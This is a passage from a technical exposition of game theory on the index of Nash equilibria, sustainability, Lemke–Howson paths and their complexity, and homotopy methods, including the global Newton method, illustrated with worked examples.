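The −1s are the informative ones, but the usual ways of reaching an equilibrium lead to +1s. Govindan and colleagues cite work by Herings and Peeters showing this for several path-following algorithms. The Lemke–Howson algorithm usually starts from the artificial equilibrium, an all-zero point that counts as −1, and the two ends of each of its paths have opposite signs. Someone whose equilibrium came from such a run can therefore expect its index to prove nothing about the rest. (Producing a +1 on demand is still difficult: Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, show that it is complete for a class of hard search problems.)

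Learning processes have the same bias. Suppose the players of Example A are near (1/3, 2/3, 0), and the row player shifts slightly from strategy 1 to strategy 2. Strategy 1 then becomes better for the column player, who shifts towards it. This makes strategy 2 better for the row player, who shifts further towards it, and both players move away from the equilibrium.

McLennan calls an adjustment process natural if no player moves in a direction that lowers their own payoff against the others' current play, and if the process stays still at every equilibrium and nowhere else. An equilibrium is stable if the process returns to it from every nearby starting point. Demichelis and Ritzberger proved in 2003 that an isolated equilibrium can be stable under a natural process only if its index is +1. A natural process may still approach an equilibrium of index −1 from special starting points. In Example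 A, the players approach (1/3, 2/3, 0) if they start with the same mixture of strategies 1 and 2 and adjust identically, but even a slight difference between them prevents this.

The qualification "natural" matters because other processes can reach equilibria of index −1. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes one that moves in a straight line from the current state of play towards a chosen equilibrium, whatever its index. But this process requires knowing the target in advance, and players who followed it towards an equilibrium of index −1 would sometimes have to accept lower payoffs.

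An index of +1 does not guarantee stability either. Example B has a totally mixed equilibrium with index +1. Suppose that player 1 starts choosing In slightly more often than at this equilibrium, and player 2 slightly less often. In now earns more than Out for player 1 and less than Out for player 2, so each wants to move further in the direction they have already moved. If each player shifts towards whichever choice currently earns more, play can be expected to settle only at one of the four pure equilibria, however many times we restart it. According to Govindan and colleagues, nobody knows whether every regular game has an equilibrium that is stable under some natural process.

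### Why a +1 equilibrium cannot reveal the others

Examining a +1 equilibrium more closely does not help, for a reason that comes from an idea of Roger Myerson's. In 1996 Myerson asked which equilibria could persist as conventions in a society that plays the same game repeatedly, and guessed that the index was related to the answer. Josef Hofbauer made this idea precise by calling an equilibrium *sustainable* if it can be made the only equilibrium by adding or deleting inferior strategies. A strategy is inferior if it does strictly worse than the player's equilibrium strategy when the other players play their equilibrium strategies.

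Hofbauer conjectured that a regular equilibrium is sustainable exactly when its index is +1. Von Schemde and von Stengel proved this for two-player games in 2008. Govindan and colleagues proved it for games with any number of players and for every isolated equilibrium, regular or not. They also showed that an equilibrium with index +1 can be made unique by adding strategies, without deleting any.

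For a strict equilibrium, adding one strategy per player is enough. Here is Example A with a fourth strategy. The game is still symmetric, and each entry is the payoff to a player using the row strategy against an opponent using the column strategy.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| **Strategy 2** | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Strategy 3** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
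| **Strategy 4** | 3 | 4 | 1/2 | −1 |

Strategy 4, the new strategy, beats strategies 1 and 2 in every column, so neither of those can appear in an equilibrium. Once they are removed, strategy 3 beats strategy 4 in both remaining columns, so the only equilibrium left is the one where both players play strategy 3. Yet strategy 4 is an inferior reply to strategy 3, earning 1/2 instead of 1.

Making a mixed equilibrium unique requires more elaborate additions to the game. In the three-item naming game, with a prize of 10 for a match, the equilibrium in which both players name each item with probability 1/3 has index +1. Govindan and colleagues make it the only equilibrium by giving one player three extra strategies.

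Half of the theorem's proof is short. Adding or deleting inferior strategies doesn't change an equilibrium's index, and a game's only equilibrium must have index +1. For the other half, suppose the known equilibrium has index +1. The indices of the others then add up to zero, so by a theorem of topology we can alter Nash's map away from the known equilibrium so that no other fixed point remains. The hard part is to find strategies and payoffs that produce the altered map. If the known equilibrium has index −1, the indices of the others add up to +2, and no such alteration can remove them all.

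A local test uses only information about a +1 equilibrium and its surroundings, such as the payoffs of the strategies in use, the players' best responses to nearby play, and the index. The strategies added in the enlarged game are still inferior when play is close to the equilibrium, so the best responses there are the same as before. The test must therefore give the same result for both games, although the original may have other equilibria and the known equilibrium is the only one in the enlarged game. A procedure that can distinguish the two games has to use payoffs that matter only far from the known equilibrium, or some fact about the game as a whole.

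Symmetry is such a fact, because in a symmetric game we can count only the symmetric equilibria, where both players use the same mixed strategy. Nash's map takes symmetric combinations to symmetric combinations, so the indices calculated within this smaller set also sum to +1 if its equilibria are regular. Shapley's formula then uses det *A* alone instead of the product of two determinants. For Example A the symmetric indices are +1 for strategy 3, +1 for (1/3, 2/3, 0) and −1 for the totally mixed equilibrium. Someone who knows only the totally mixed equilibrium learns nothing about the others from its ordinary index, but can conclude from its symmetric index that at least two other symmetric equilibria exist.

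This is consistent with sustainability, because any added strategies that make the totally mixed equilibrium unique must break the game's symmetry. *Geometry and equilibria in bimatrix games* (Balthasar, 2009) proves the corresponding theorem for added strategies that preserve the symmetry: a symmetric equilibrium can be made the only symmetric equilibrium exactly when its symmetric index is +1.

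The theorem requires the added strategies to be strictly worse and the number of players to stay fixed. Govindan and colleagues give a three-player game with only one equilibrium, in which two players toss fair coins to choose their strategies. Some of the unused strategies are also best responses, and deleting them leaves an ordinary coordination game in which the same equilibrium has index −1.

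### Degenerate equilibria and components

If an equilibrium is not regular, the formulas may fail, and the index can be an integer other than +1 or −1. The indices of all components still sum to +1, so if the known component has any other index, the game has at least one more component of equilibria.

Sometimes the sum rule is also the easiest way to calculate the index. In the game where two players each earn 1 if both choose the second option and 0 otherwise, there are two equilibria, both isolated. The one where both choose the second option is strict and has index +1, so by the sum rule the other must have index 0. A game with only regular equilibria would have an odd number of them. Adding a small bonus for choosing the second option removes the index-0 equilibrium.

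That shortcut requires knowing every other equilibrium, which our searcher doesn't. The standard alternative is to change the payoffs slightly, find the regular equilibria that appear nearby and add up their indices. Pahl points out that there is no general rule for how small the change must be or how to find all the nearby equilibria. He develops an algebraic method that avoids changing the payoffs.

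One of Pahl's examples is a three-player game that McLennan credits to E. Solan and O. N. Solan. Each player chooses *a* or *b*, and *b* always earns 0. Choosing *a* earns 1 if the other two match. If they differ, it earns 3 when the next player in the order 1, 2, 3, 1 is the one who chose *a*, and −5 when the previous player is. Everyone tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium. Let *z*, *x* and *y* be the amounts by which the probabilities of *a* for players 1, 2 and 3 exceed 1/2. The indifference equations become

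*x* − *y* + *xy* = 0, *y* − *z* + *yz* = 0, *z* − *x* + *zx* = 0.

At the equilibrium, where all three variables are zero, the Jacobian determinant is zero too, so its sign is no help. But the second equation gives *y* = *z*/(1 + *z*) and the third gives *x* = *z*/(1 − *z*). Substituting both into the first leaves

3*z*²/((1 − *z*)(1 + *z*)) = 0.

The left side touches zero at *z* = 0 without changing sign, so the index is 0. If the lowest power of *z* were odd, the index would be +1 or −1. A small bonus to player 1 for choosing *a* raises the left side above zero, and the equilibrium vanishes. Someone who knows only this equilibrium can infer from its index of 0 that there is another, and all three players choosing *a* is indeed a strict equilibrium.

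Pahl's general formula covers systems that do not reduce to one variable. It starts from the power series in the variables and treats two series as equal if they differ by a combination of the equations. If the resulting algebra has finite dimension, the absolute value of the index is that dimension minus twice the dimension of a largest ideal in which the product of any two elements is zero. In the example these dimensions are 2 and 1, so the index is again 0. A related formula gives the sign.

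Pahl proves that when the Jacobian's rank is one less than full, as it is here, the index can only be 0, +1 or −1. The index is 0 exactly when some arbitrarily small change in payoffs leaves no equilibrium nearby. Without the restriction on rank, every integer is the index of some isolated totally mixed equilibrium of a three-player game. In a two-player game, an isolated totally mixed equilibrium always has index +1 or −1.

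A connected set of equilibria also has an index, which equals the sum of the indices of the nearby equilibria in any sufficiently close game, as *Characterization of Hyperstability* explains. This index can be any integer, even with two players. For example, suppose the row player in the naming game with three items and a prize of 1 can opt out for a certain 0.9, leaving the column player with 0. The three pure equilibria remain because they give the row player 1, but the mixed ones disappear because they gave the row player at most 1/2. In every other equilibrium of the new game, the row player opts out and the column player names no item with probability above 0.9. These equilibria form one component. Since all the indices sum to 1 and each pure equilibrium has index 1, the component has index 1 − 3 = −2. With *n* items, its index is 1 − *n*. In *A geometric-combinatorial approach to index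 and stability in bimatrix games*, von Schemde (2004) uses outside options of this kind to construct components of any index.

The three crossing segments of the modified Example B, at *k* = 1, form another such component. The only other equilibria are the four pure ones, which are all strict, so the component's index is −3. For *k* slightly above 1, the component breaks up into two totally mixed equilibria, whose indices cancel, and three equilibria of index −1, in each of which one player plays Out.

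If some of the unknown equilibria may be degenerate, a known equilibrium with index −1 guarantees only one other component, instead of the two deduced earlier. Govindan and colleagues give a three-player game, whose players have five, three and two strategies, with exactly two equilibria: a mixed one with index −1 and a pure one with index +2.

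## Following Lemke–Howson paths from the known equilibrium

If a known equilibrium has index −1, the game must have others, but the index does not show where they are. In a two-player game, the algorithm that C. E. Lemke and J. T. Howson published in 1964 can find one of them. Starting from a known equilibrium, it leads either to a different equilibrium or to the artificial equilibrium. We assume for now that the game is nondegenerate.

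### Polytopes and labels

Each pure strategy of either player has its own label, so a 3 × 3 game has six labels, Rows 1 to 3 and Columns 1 to 3. A player's mixed strategy has the labels of the player's own pure strategies that it leaves unplayed and of the opponent's pure strategies that are best responses to it. A label is missing from both players' mixed strategies exactly when its pure strategy is played but is not a best response. By Nash's test, the two mixed strategies therefore form an equilibrium exactly when every label appears on at least one of them.

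We divide the row player's probabilities by the payoff that the column player gets from a best response, first adding a constant if necessary to make this payoff positive. Every best column now earns exactly 1 and every other column earns less. The rescaled strategies therefore satisfy two sets of inequalities: no entry is negative, and no column earns more than 1. These inequalities define the row player's *best-response polytope*. The column player's polytope comes from the row player's payoffs in the same way. On each flat face, or *facet*, one inequality holds with equality, which gives the facet its label.

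Dividing the entries by their sum recovers the probabilities, except at the corner where all entries are zero. When both players are at that corner, they are at the artificial equilibrium, which has all the labels because every pure strategy is unplayed.

In Example A the two polytopes are identical. The row player's polytope is the set of nonnegative points with 3*x*₂ ≤ 1, 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ ≤ 1 and 3*x*₁ + *x*₃ ≤ 1. It has eight corners, or *vertices*, listed here as mixed strategies.

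| Vertex | Own strategies not played | Opponent's best responses |
|---|---|---|
| All-zero corner | 1, 2, 3 | none |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2, 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1, 3 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1, 2 | 3 |
| (0, 1/4, 3/4) | 1 | 1, 3 |
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 3 | 1, 2 |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 3 | 2, 3 |
| (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | none | 1, 2, 3 |

Each vertex has three labels, and an edge joins two vertices that share two of them. An equilibrium is a pair of vertices, one for each player, that together have all six labels.

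### Following a path

The algorithm allows one chosen label to be missing. Suppose we start at the artificial equilibrium of Example A and choose Row 2.

| Step | Player who moves | From | To | Label dropped | Label picked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row | all-zero corner | (0, 1, 0) | Row 2 | Column 1 |
| 2 | Column | all-zero corner | (1, 0, 0) | Column 1 | Row 3 |
| 3 | Row | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1/4, 3/4) | Row 3 | Column 3 |
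| 4 | Column | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | Column 3 | Column 1 |
| 5 | Row | (0, 1/4, 3/4) | (0, 0, 1) | Column 1 | Row 2 |

After step 1, both players have the label Column 1, so the column player can drop it. After step 2, both have Row 3, so the row player drops it. The players alternate like this until one of them picks up the missing label. All six labels are then present, and the path has reached the equilibrium where both play strategy 3.

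Each step along the path is forced. A pair of vertices that lacks only the chosen label has exactly one duplicate label, which either player could drop, and one of these moves goes back along the path while the other goes forward. From a pair with all the labels, the only move is to drop the chosen label. The path therefore cannot revisit a pair, and since there are finitely many pairs, it must end at another one with all the labels.

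A computer can do this without listing the vertices. For each column it keeps a *slack*, the amount by which that column's payoff falls short of 1. The row player's polytope then becomes the equations

*s*₁ = 1 − 3*x*₂, *s*₂ = 1 − 2*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, *s*₃ = 1 − 3*x*₁ − *x*₃,

with all variables nonnegative, and the column player's polytope gives three similar equations. Every label corresponds to a variable that is zero. In step 1, *x*₂ increases from zero until some slack runs out. The slack *s*₁ does so at *x*₂ = 1/3, before *s*₂ would at 1/2, so Column 1 becomes a best response. The next variable to increase is then *y*₁, the column player's entry for Column 1. In general, when a strategy's slack reaches zero, its entry in the player's strategy increases next, and vice versa. This is *complementary pivoting*.

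To start from a known equilibrium, we only have to solve the equations for the variables that are positive there. The same pivoting rule then applies.

### Every missing label pairs the equilibria

For a fixed missing label, each equilibrium is the end of exactly one path, and so is the artificial equilibrium. The paths therefore divide them all into pairs. A different label may pair them differently, so there are *m* + *n* paths to try from a known equilibrium of an *m* × *n* game.

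Von Stengel illustrates this with the following game.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

A Lemke–Howson path from a pure equilibrium returns to the artificial equilibrium in two steps if the missing label is a strategy that the pure equilibrium uses. So if we know the pure equilibrium (Row 1, Column 1), choosing Row 1 as the missing label won't find another equilibrium.

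Choosing Row 2 works better because the path leads to a second equilibrium. The row player shifts probability from Row 1 to Row 2 until Column 2 ties with Column 1, at (2/3, 1/3, 0). The column player then shifts probability towards Column 2 until Row 2 ties with Row 1, at (2/3, 1/3), where the path ends.

From there, we can drop the label Row 1. The Row 1 path from the pure equilibrium leads to the artificial one, so this path must end somewhere new. It ends at the game's only other equilibrium, where the players use (0, 3/5, 2/5) and (1/3, 2/3).

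### Why the two ends have opposite index

Von Stengel gives a short version of Shapley's argument, treating the two polytopes as a single one whose points are pairs of rescaled strategies. At a vertex with all the labels, each facet that meets there has an outward normal vector. The sign of the determinant of these vectors, arranged in the order of their labels, gives the index after a correction that depends only on the dimension.

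A step along an edge replaces one of these vectors and keeps the others, which are all perpendicular to the edge. The old vector points backwards along the edge and the new one points forwards, so the determinant changes sign.

If the new facet has a duplicate label, we exchange its vector with that of the other facet carrying the label, which puts the new vector in its proper place. The exchange reverses the sign again, and the next step replaces the vector we moved out. The last step brings in the missing label and needs no exchange, so the determinant has opposite signs at the two ends of the path.

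The artificial equilibrium is assigned index −1, so no path joins it to an equilibrium of index −1. From a known equilibrium of index −1, the path for any label therefore leads to a new equilibrium, which has index +1. From an equilibrium of index +1, the path may instead end at the artificial equilibrium. For each label, this happens from exactly one equilibrium, but it may be the same one for every label.

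### A game whose paths reach everything

In the naming game with three items and a prize of 1, the payoff of each column is the row player's probability for that item, so the row player's polytope is the cube in which every entry lies between 0 and 1. The column player's polytope is the same cube.

Each vertex of the cube corresponds to the set of items whose entries are 1. An item's matching column is a best response if the item is in the row player's set, and its matching row is unplayed otherwise. All six labels are present exactly when both players have the same set. The seven nonempty sets give the seven equilibria, and the empty set gives the artificial equilibrium.

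Suppose the known equilibrium is the one where both players name item 1, and the missing label is Row 2. The row player adds item 2 and picks up the label Column 2. The column player then adds item 2 and picks up Row 2. After these two steps, both players choose evenly between items 1 and 2.

In general, when the missing label is the row or column for some item, the path adds that item to both players' sets if it was absent and removes it if it was present. Each such path changes the size of the set by one, which reverses the sign of the index, as every Lemke–Howson path must.

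We can turn any nonempty set into any other by adding and removing items one at a time, without passing through the empty set. We can therefore reach all seven equilibria from any one of them, and the same is true with more items.

### Example A and its inaccessible equilibria

An equilibrium is *accessible* if some chain of Lemke–Howson paths leads to it from the artificial equilibrium. McKelvey and McLennan describe the natural way to find all the accessible equilibria, which is to follow the path for every missing label from the artificial equilibrium, then do the same from each equilibrium found, until no new ones appear.

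In Example A, this procedure stops after one equilibrium. We have seen that the path for Row 2 leads to the equilibrium where both players play strategy 3. The path for Row 3 reaches the same equilibrium in two steps, as each player in turn moves to strategy 3. The path for Row 1 takes three steps. The row player moves to strategy 1, then the column player moves to strategy 3, and then the row player moves to strategy 3. The game is symmetric, so the three column labels give the same paths with the players exchanged.

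All six paths from the artificial equilibrium therefore end at the equilibrium given by strategy 3. The six paths from that equilibrium all lead back to the artificial one, so for someone who knows only this equilibrium, following them reveals no other. The same happens in the enlarged version of Example A, where strategy 3 gives the only equilibrium. Returning to the artificial equilibrium with every label is therefore no evidence that an equilibrium is unique.

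The other two equilibria must be partners for every label. For example, suppose we know (1/3, 2/3, 0) and choose Row 1 as the missing label.

1. The column player moves to (2/3, 1/3, 0). Row 1 stops being a best response, and Row 3 becomes one.
2. The row player starts playing Row 3 and moves to (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), where Column 3 becomes a best response.
3. The column player starts playing Column 3 and also moves to (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), where Row 1 becomes a best response again.

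This is the totally mixed equilibrium, and the same path leads from it back to (1/3, 2/3, 0). Someone who knows either of these equilibria can find the other with any label, and can then find strategy 3 with an ordinary run from the artificial equilibrium. These two runs complete the list, which repeated runs from the artificial equilibrium alone would never do.

Example A is Wilson's game, and von Stengel describes its paths in the same way. If the payoffs change by a small enough amount, the vertices move slightly but keep their labels and connections, so the other equilibria remain inaccessible.

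The index test cannot detect this kind of gap either. For any missing label, the accessible equilibria and the artificial one form pairs of opposite index. Their indices add up to zero, so without the artificial equilibrium they add up to +1. A complete list of accessible equilibria therefore always passes the test, even if the game has others. The inaccessible equilibria also form pairs of opposite index, so a list made by following every chain of paths from one of them has indices that add up to zero. That list fails the test, which shows that it is incomplete.

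### Changing the payoffs to change the paths

According to McKelvey and McLennan, Shapley showed in 1981 that a change in payoffs can alter which equilibria are accessible without altering the set of equilibria. A simple change of this kind in Example A is to exchange the row player's payoffs in Rows 1 and 2, so that Row 1 pays (2, 2, 0) and Row 2 pays (0, 3, 0), and leave the column player's payoffs alone. Rows 1 and 2 earn the same as each other at each of the three equilibria, so all three remain equilibria. Rechecking the vertices in the table shows that there are no new ones.

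The paths are different, however. Start at the artificial equilibrium and let the missing label be Column 2.

1. The column player moves to Column 2, against which Row 2 is now the best response.
2. The row player moves to Row 2, against which Column 1 is the best response.
3. The column player shifts towards Column 1 until Row 1 ties with Row 2, at (1/3, 2/3, 0).
4. The row player shifts towards Row 1 until Column 2 ties with Column 1, also at (1/3, 2/3, 0).

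In the original game, Row 1 was the best response to Column 2, and the path went to strategy 3 instead. The path for this label from the artificial equilibrium now ends at a different equilibrium, so the path from strategy 3 leads to the totally mixed equilibrium. The label Row 1 still connects that equilibrium to (1/3, 2/3, 0). Someone who knew only strategy 3 could now find both of the others. The exchange also changes the index of (1/3, 2/3, 0) from −1 to +1 and that of the totally mixed equilibrium from +1 to −1.

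We could choose this exchange because we already knew all three equilibria and saw that the two rows tie at each of them. Someone who knows only strategy 3 cannot tell whether a change in the payoffs will preserve equilibria they have not found. They can still try changes and apply Nash's test in the original game to whatever they find, but other equilibria may exist even if they find nothing new.

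McKelvey and McLennan note that Shapley gave no general method for making every equilibrium accessible. In 2002, von Stengel mentioned Shapley's more general methods only as a potential way around the problem.

Degenerate games need an extra rule, because several variables can reach zero at once. The standard rule breaks ties as if the right-hand sides of the equations were larger by tiny, unequal amounts. A path then has only one way to continue, and it still ends at an equilibrium. But if a known degenerate equilibrium disappears under this small change, no path starts from it.

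### How long a path can be

The paths so far have taken at most five steps. In *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, Savani and von Stengel (2006) constructed *d* × *d* games, for every even *d*, in which the number of steps grows exponentially whichever label is missing. It matters that this holds for every label, because the missing label is the only free choice in the algorithm. If one label always gave a short path, trying them all in parallel would find an equilibrium quickly.

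Their construction uses polytopes whose vertices follow a simple pattern of zeros and ones, so the steps can be counted exactly. The longest paths take 4 steps when *d* = 2, 20 when *d* = 4 and 88 when *d* = 6, and these lengths continue as every third Fibonacci number minus one. The shortest path takes 16 steps when *d* = 6 and 68 when *d* = 10, and its length grows roughly in proportion to 1.43ᵈ. By their formula, a 50 × 50 game of this kind takes more than 126 million steps even with the best choice of label.

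Each of these games has only one equilibrium, and it is totally mixed. Any path from it therefore leads, after exponentially many steps, only to the artificial equilibrium. Yet the equilibrium itself is easy to find by assuming that both players use all their strategies and solving the indifference equations. Savani and von Stengel also constructed *d* × 2*d* games with many equilibria, where randomly reordering the columns makes guessing the supports slow too. If supports are tried one after another, the average number of attempts grows about as fast as 1.66ᵈ.

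*Imitation Games and Computation* relates these results to work by Walter Morris, who in 1994 found exponentially long paths on a single labelled polytope. The Lemke–Howson algorithm follows the same kind of path in a game where one player earns 1 for copying the other's choice and 0 otherwise.

### No general shortcut to the end of the path

A long path would matter less if we could calculate where it ends without following it. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) proves that finding any of the equilibria that the algorithm reaches from the artificial equilibrium is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. This problem is in the class because a computer following a path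 has to store only its current position. A fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

The proof starts from a problem about an enormous collection of points joined into separate lines. A short program calculates each point's neighbours, and the task is to find the other end of the line that starts at a given point. Papadimitriou had already shown that this problem is PSPACE-complete. Goldberg and colleagues build a game in which the equilibrium reached by the algorithm encodes the answer. Since the algorithm can start with any missing label, they include two copies of the part that encodes the lines, so that at least one copy does not contain the missing label and gives the answer.

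Finding the end of a particular path is apparently much harder than finding the end of any path at all. Nash's test quickly confirms that a proposed pair of strategies is an equilibrium, but there is no known quick test of whether a given path leads to it. The theorem therefore does not rule out finding some equilibrium faster by another method. It also concerns the worst case, and many games, including the naming game, have short paths.

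The result extends to *homotopy* methods, which start with an easy game and follow an equilibrium as the payoffs gradually change to those of the game we want to solve. The Lemke–Howson algorithm is one such method. Its missing label corresponds to a pure strategy that receives a bonus, and every point on the path is an equilibrium of the game with a suitable bonus. On the path from (1/3, 2/3, 0) in Example A, the bonus for Row 1 rises from 0 to 1 in the first step, stays at 1 in the second and falls back to 0 in the third. If we start from strategy 3 instead, the row player switches to Row 1 when the bonus reaches 1. The bonus then grows without limit while nothing else changes, which corresponds to reaching the artificial equilibrium.

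Goldberg and colleagues prove PSPACE-completeness for several homotopy methods, including the *linear tracing procedure* of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. This procedure starts with a game in which each player has one strategy that is best whatever the other does, then blends in the payoffs of the actual game. Even approximating the equilibrium it selects is PSPACE-complete with two players. The weight on the actual game's payoffs may also have to switch between rising and falling exponentially many times. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) covers these results and Scarf's algorithm, which finds approximate equilibria of games with any number of players by following a path through a grid of small cells.

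Goldberg and colleagues found no single theorem that covers all path-following algorithms. One obstacle is that when lines cross in two dimensions, the usual construction reconnects them at the crossing. The set of endpoints stays the same, but the path from a given starting point may lead to a different endpoint.

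## Following equilibria while the payoffs change

Homotopy methods work with any number of players and can change the payoffs in ways other than the bonus on a Lemke–Howson path. A parameter measures how far the change has gone. Each time the parameter passes through the value that gives the original game, the players are in an equilibrium of that game.

Most programs stop the first time this happens. Someone who already has an equilibrium can instead start from it or let the program continue past it.

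### A curve that crosses the original game three times

Take the naming game with two items, a coordination game in which both players earn 1 for a match, and call the items strategies 1 and 2. Now pay each player a bonus *g* for choosing strategy 1. A negative *g* is a fine. If the opponent plays strategy 1 with probability *p*, strategy 1 earns *p* + *g* and strategy 2 earns 1 − *p*. In every equilibrium both players use the same mixed strategy, and there are three kinds:

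- both always play strategy 1, if *g* is at least −1
- both play strategy 1 with probability (1 − *g*)/2, if *g* is between −1 and 1
- both always play strategy 2, if *g* is at most 1

On a graph with *g* running across and the probability of strategy 2 running upwards, these three pieces join into a Z.

At *g* = 2, the only equilibrium is for both players to play strategy 1. They keep playing it as *g* falls, and at *g* = 0 this is the first equilibrium of the original game. At *g* = −1 the two strategies give equal payoffs, and below that value this equilibrium no longer exists. The curve turns there, and *g* rises while the players mix. When *g* reaches 0 again, each strategy has probability 1/2, which is the second equilibrium. The curve turns again at *g* = 1. From there both play strategy 2 as *g* falls, which gives the third equilibrium at *g* = 0.

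The bonus is falling at the first and third crossings and rising at the second, and the three equilibria have indices +1, −1 and +1. In general, if we follow a curve from a large bonus and all the equilibria it passes through are regular, the bonus alternately falls and rises through zero, and the index is +1 where it falls and −1 where it rises.

If we know that both players choosing strategy 1 is an equilibrium, we can therefore find the other two by lowering *g* and following the path of equilibria around both turns. Raising *g* would not lead to either of them, so it is worth trying both directions.

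### The global Newton method

*A global Newton method to compute Nash equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2003) extended this to any finite game. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2011) explains the steps. Every pure strategy of every player gets its own random bonus, and a single number λ multiplies all the bonuses. When λ is large, each player picks the strategy with the largest bonus, so there is only one equilibrium. The method follows this equilibrium as λ falls.

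The variables are the heights from the structure theorem, where a strategy's height is its expected payoff plus its probability. There is one equation for each height, and λ is one extra unknown, so the solutions normally form a curve. At each step the program computes the matrix of partial derivatives of the equations with respect to the heights. The determinant of this matrix gives the rate at which λ changes, and its cofactors give the rates for the heights. At a turning point the determinant is zero, so λ stops for a moment while the heights keep changing, and a program that could only lower λ would get stuck.

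For almost every choice of bonuses, the curve has no forks or ends. It must eventually go to λ = −∞, so it crosses λ = 0 an odd number of times. For very negative λ there is again only one equilibrium, because each player picks the strategy with the smallest bonus. Any equilibrium of the original game that this curve misses must therefore lie on a closed loop.

To start from a known equilibrium, we set λ = 0, choose any bonuses and follow the curve in both directions. If the known equilibrium has index −1, each direction leads to an equilibrium of index +1, although both may lead to the same one if the curve is a loop. If it has index +1, the curve may go to infinity in both directions without reaching another equilibrium, in which case we can try other bonuses.

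Turocy ran the method once, from its usual starting point, on McKelvey and McLennan's three-player game with nine equilibria. The method found seven of them, in the order below. The indices are easy to check from the payoffs.

| Crossing | Probabilities with which players 1, 2 and 3 play their first strategies | λ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | falling | +1 |
| 2 | 1/2, 2/5, 1/4 | rising | −1 |
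| 3 | 2/5, 1/2, 1/3 | falling | +1 |
| 4 | 1/3, 1, 1/4 | rising | −1 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 0 | falling | +1 |
| 6 | 0, 1/4, 1/3 | rising | −1 |
| 7 | 0, 0, 1 | falling | +1 |

Stopping early would have missed some crossings, because λ fell below −1.1 before returning for the fourth and below −1.6 before returning for the sixth. According to the Gambit Project's *gambit-gnm*, the manual page for this program in the free software package Gambit, the current version stops at λ = −10 unless the user sets another limit.

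The run missed two equilibria. In one, all three players use their first strategies. In the other, player 3 uses his first strategy while the other two each play their two strategies with equal probability. Their indices are +1 and −1, and for these bonuses they lie on the same closed loop. Turocy's runs of two other programs happened to end at these two equilibria, so the three runs together found all nine. We know the list is complete only because a game of this size cannot have more than nine isolated equilibria.

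The computation needed for each step grows quickly with the number of players. The matrix has a row and a column for every pure strategy, and an entry that relates two players' strategies is a sum over every combination of the remaining players' strategies. If each player has two strategies, the sum has 256 terms for ten players and 262,144 for twenty. Blum and colleagues avoid this growth when each player's payoff depends on only a few other players. But there is no useful general limit on the number of steps, and the PSPACE-completeness results of Goldberg and colleagues make a general shortcut to the end of such a path unlikely.

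### A closed loop in Example A

In Example A, the Lemke–Howson path for Row 1 from (1/3, 2/3, 0) to the totally mixed equilibrium is part of a closed loop. The first four rows of the table below show this path, and the rest of the loop appears when the bonus for Row 1 is also allowed to be negative.

| Bonus for Row 1 | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | (1/3, 2/3, 0) |
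| 1 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | (2/3, 1/3, 0) |
| 1 | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3, 0) |
| 0 | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) |
| −1/3 | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | (0, 1/3, 2/3) |
| −1/3 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (0, 1/3, 2/3) |
| −1 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| −1 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | (1/3, 2/3, 0) |

Between rows of the table, the strategies and the bonus change linearly. The loop passes through the totally mixed equilibrium and returns to its start without meeting the equilibrium where both players use strategy 3. That equilibrium is on a separate curve, along which the bonus goes from large positive values to −∞ and crosses zero once. A program that starts from a large positive bonus follows this curve and finds only the strategy 3 equilibrium, however far it goes.

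All three equilibria can lie on one curve if we vary a different parameter. This parameter is a bonus *g*, the same for both players, for playing strategy 2, and we follow only symmetric equilibria.

1. For large *g* both play strategy 2. Below *g* = 1 they mix in strategy 1, and *g* falls to −1/2. On the way it passes zero at (1/3, 2/3, 0).
2. Strategy 3 then enters the mix and *g* rises to 1, passing zero at (1/6, 1/3, 1/2).
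3. Both players now use only strategy 3, and *g* falls for good, passing zero a third time.

Someone who knows only the equilibrium at strategy 3 can find the other two by following this curve backwards, which no Lemke–Howson path from strategy 3 would do. The symmetric index from the earlier section alternates in sign from one crossing to the next, and it is +1 at (1/3, 2/3, 0).

This success depends on following only symmetric equilibria. At *g* = 1 either player could also switch from strategy 2 to strategy 1 alone, so the full set of equilibria has a fork, or *bifurcation*, there. Making one player's bonus slightly larger removes the fork, but the main curve then crosses the original game only at strategy 3. A general program that ignores the game's symmetry will therefore not get the same result.

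### Tracing from a prior

Harsanyi's linear tracing procedure starts from a *prior*, a guess about how each player will play. For *t* between 0 and 1, a player's payoff is *t* times the actual payoff plus (1 − *t*) times what they would get if the others followed the prior. At *t* = 0 everyone plays a best response to the prior, and at *t* = 1 the game is the original one.

Dividing a player's payoffs in the tracing procedure by *t* leaves the best responses unchanged and gives the original payoffs plus (1 − *t*)/*t* times each strategy's payoff against the prior. Tracing is therefore the global Newton method with the payoffs against the prior as bonuses, restricted to λ ≥ 0.

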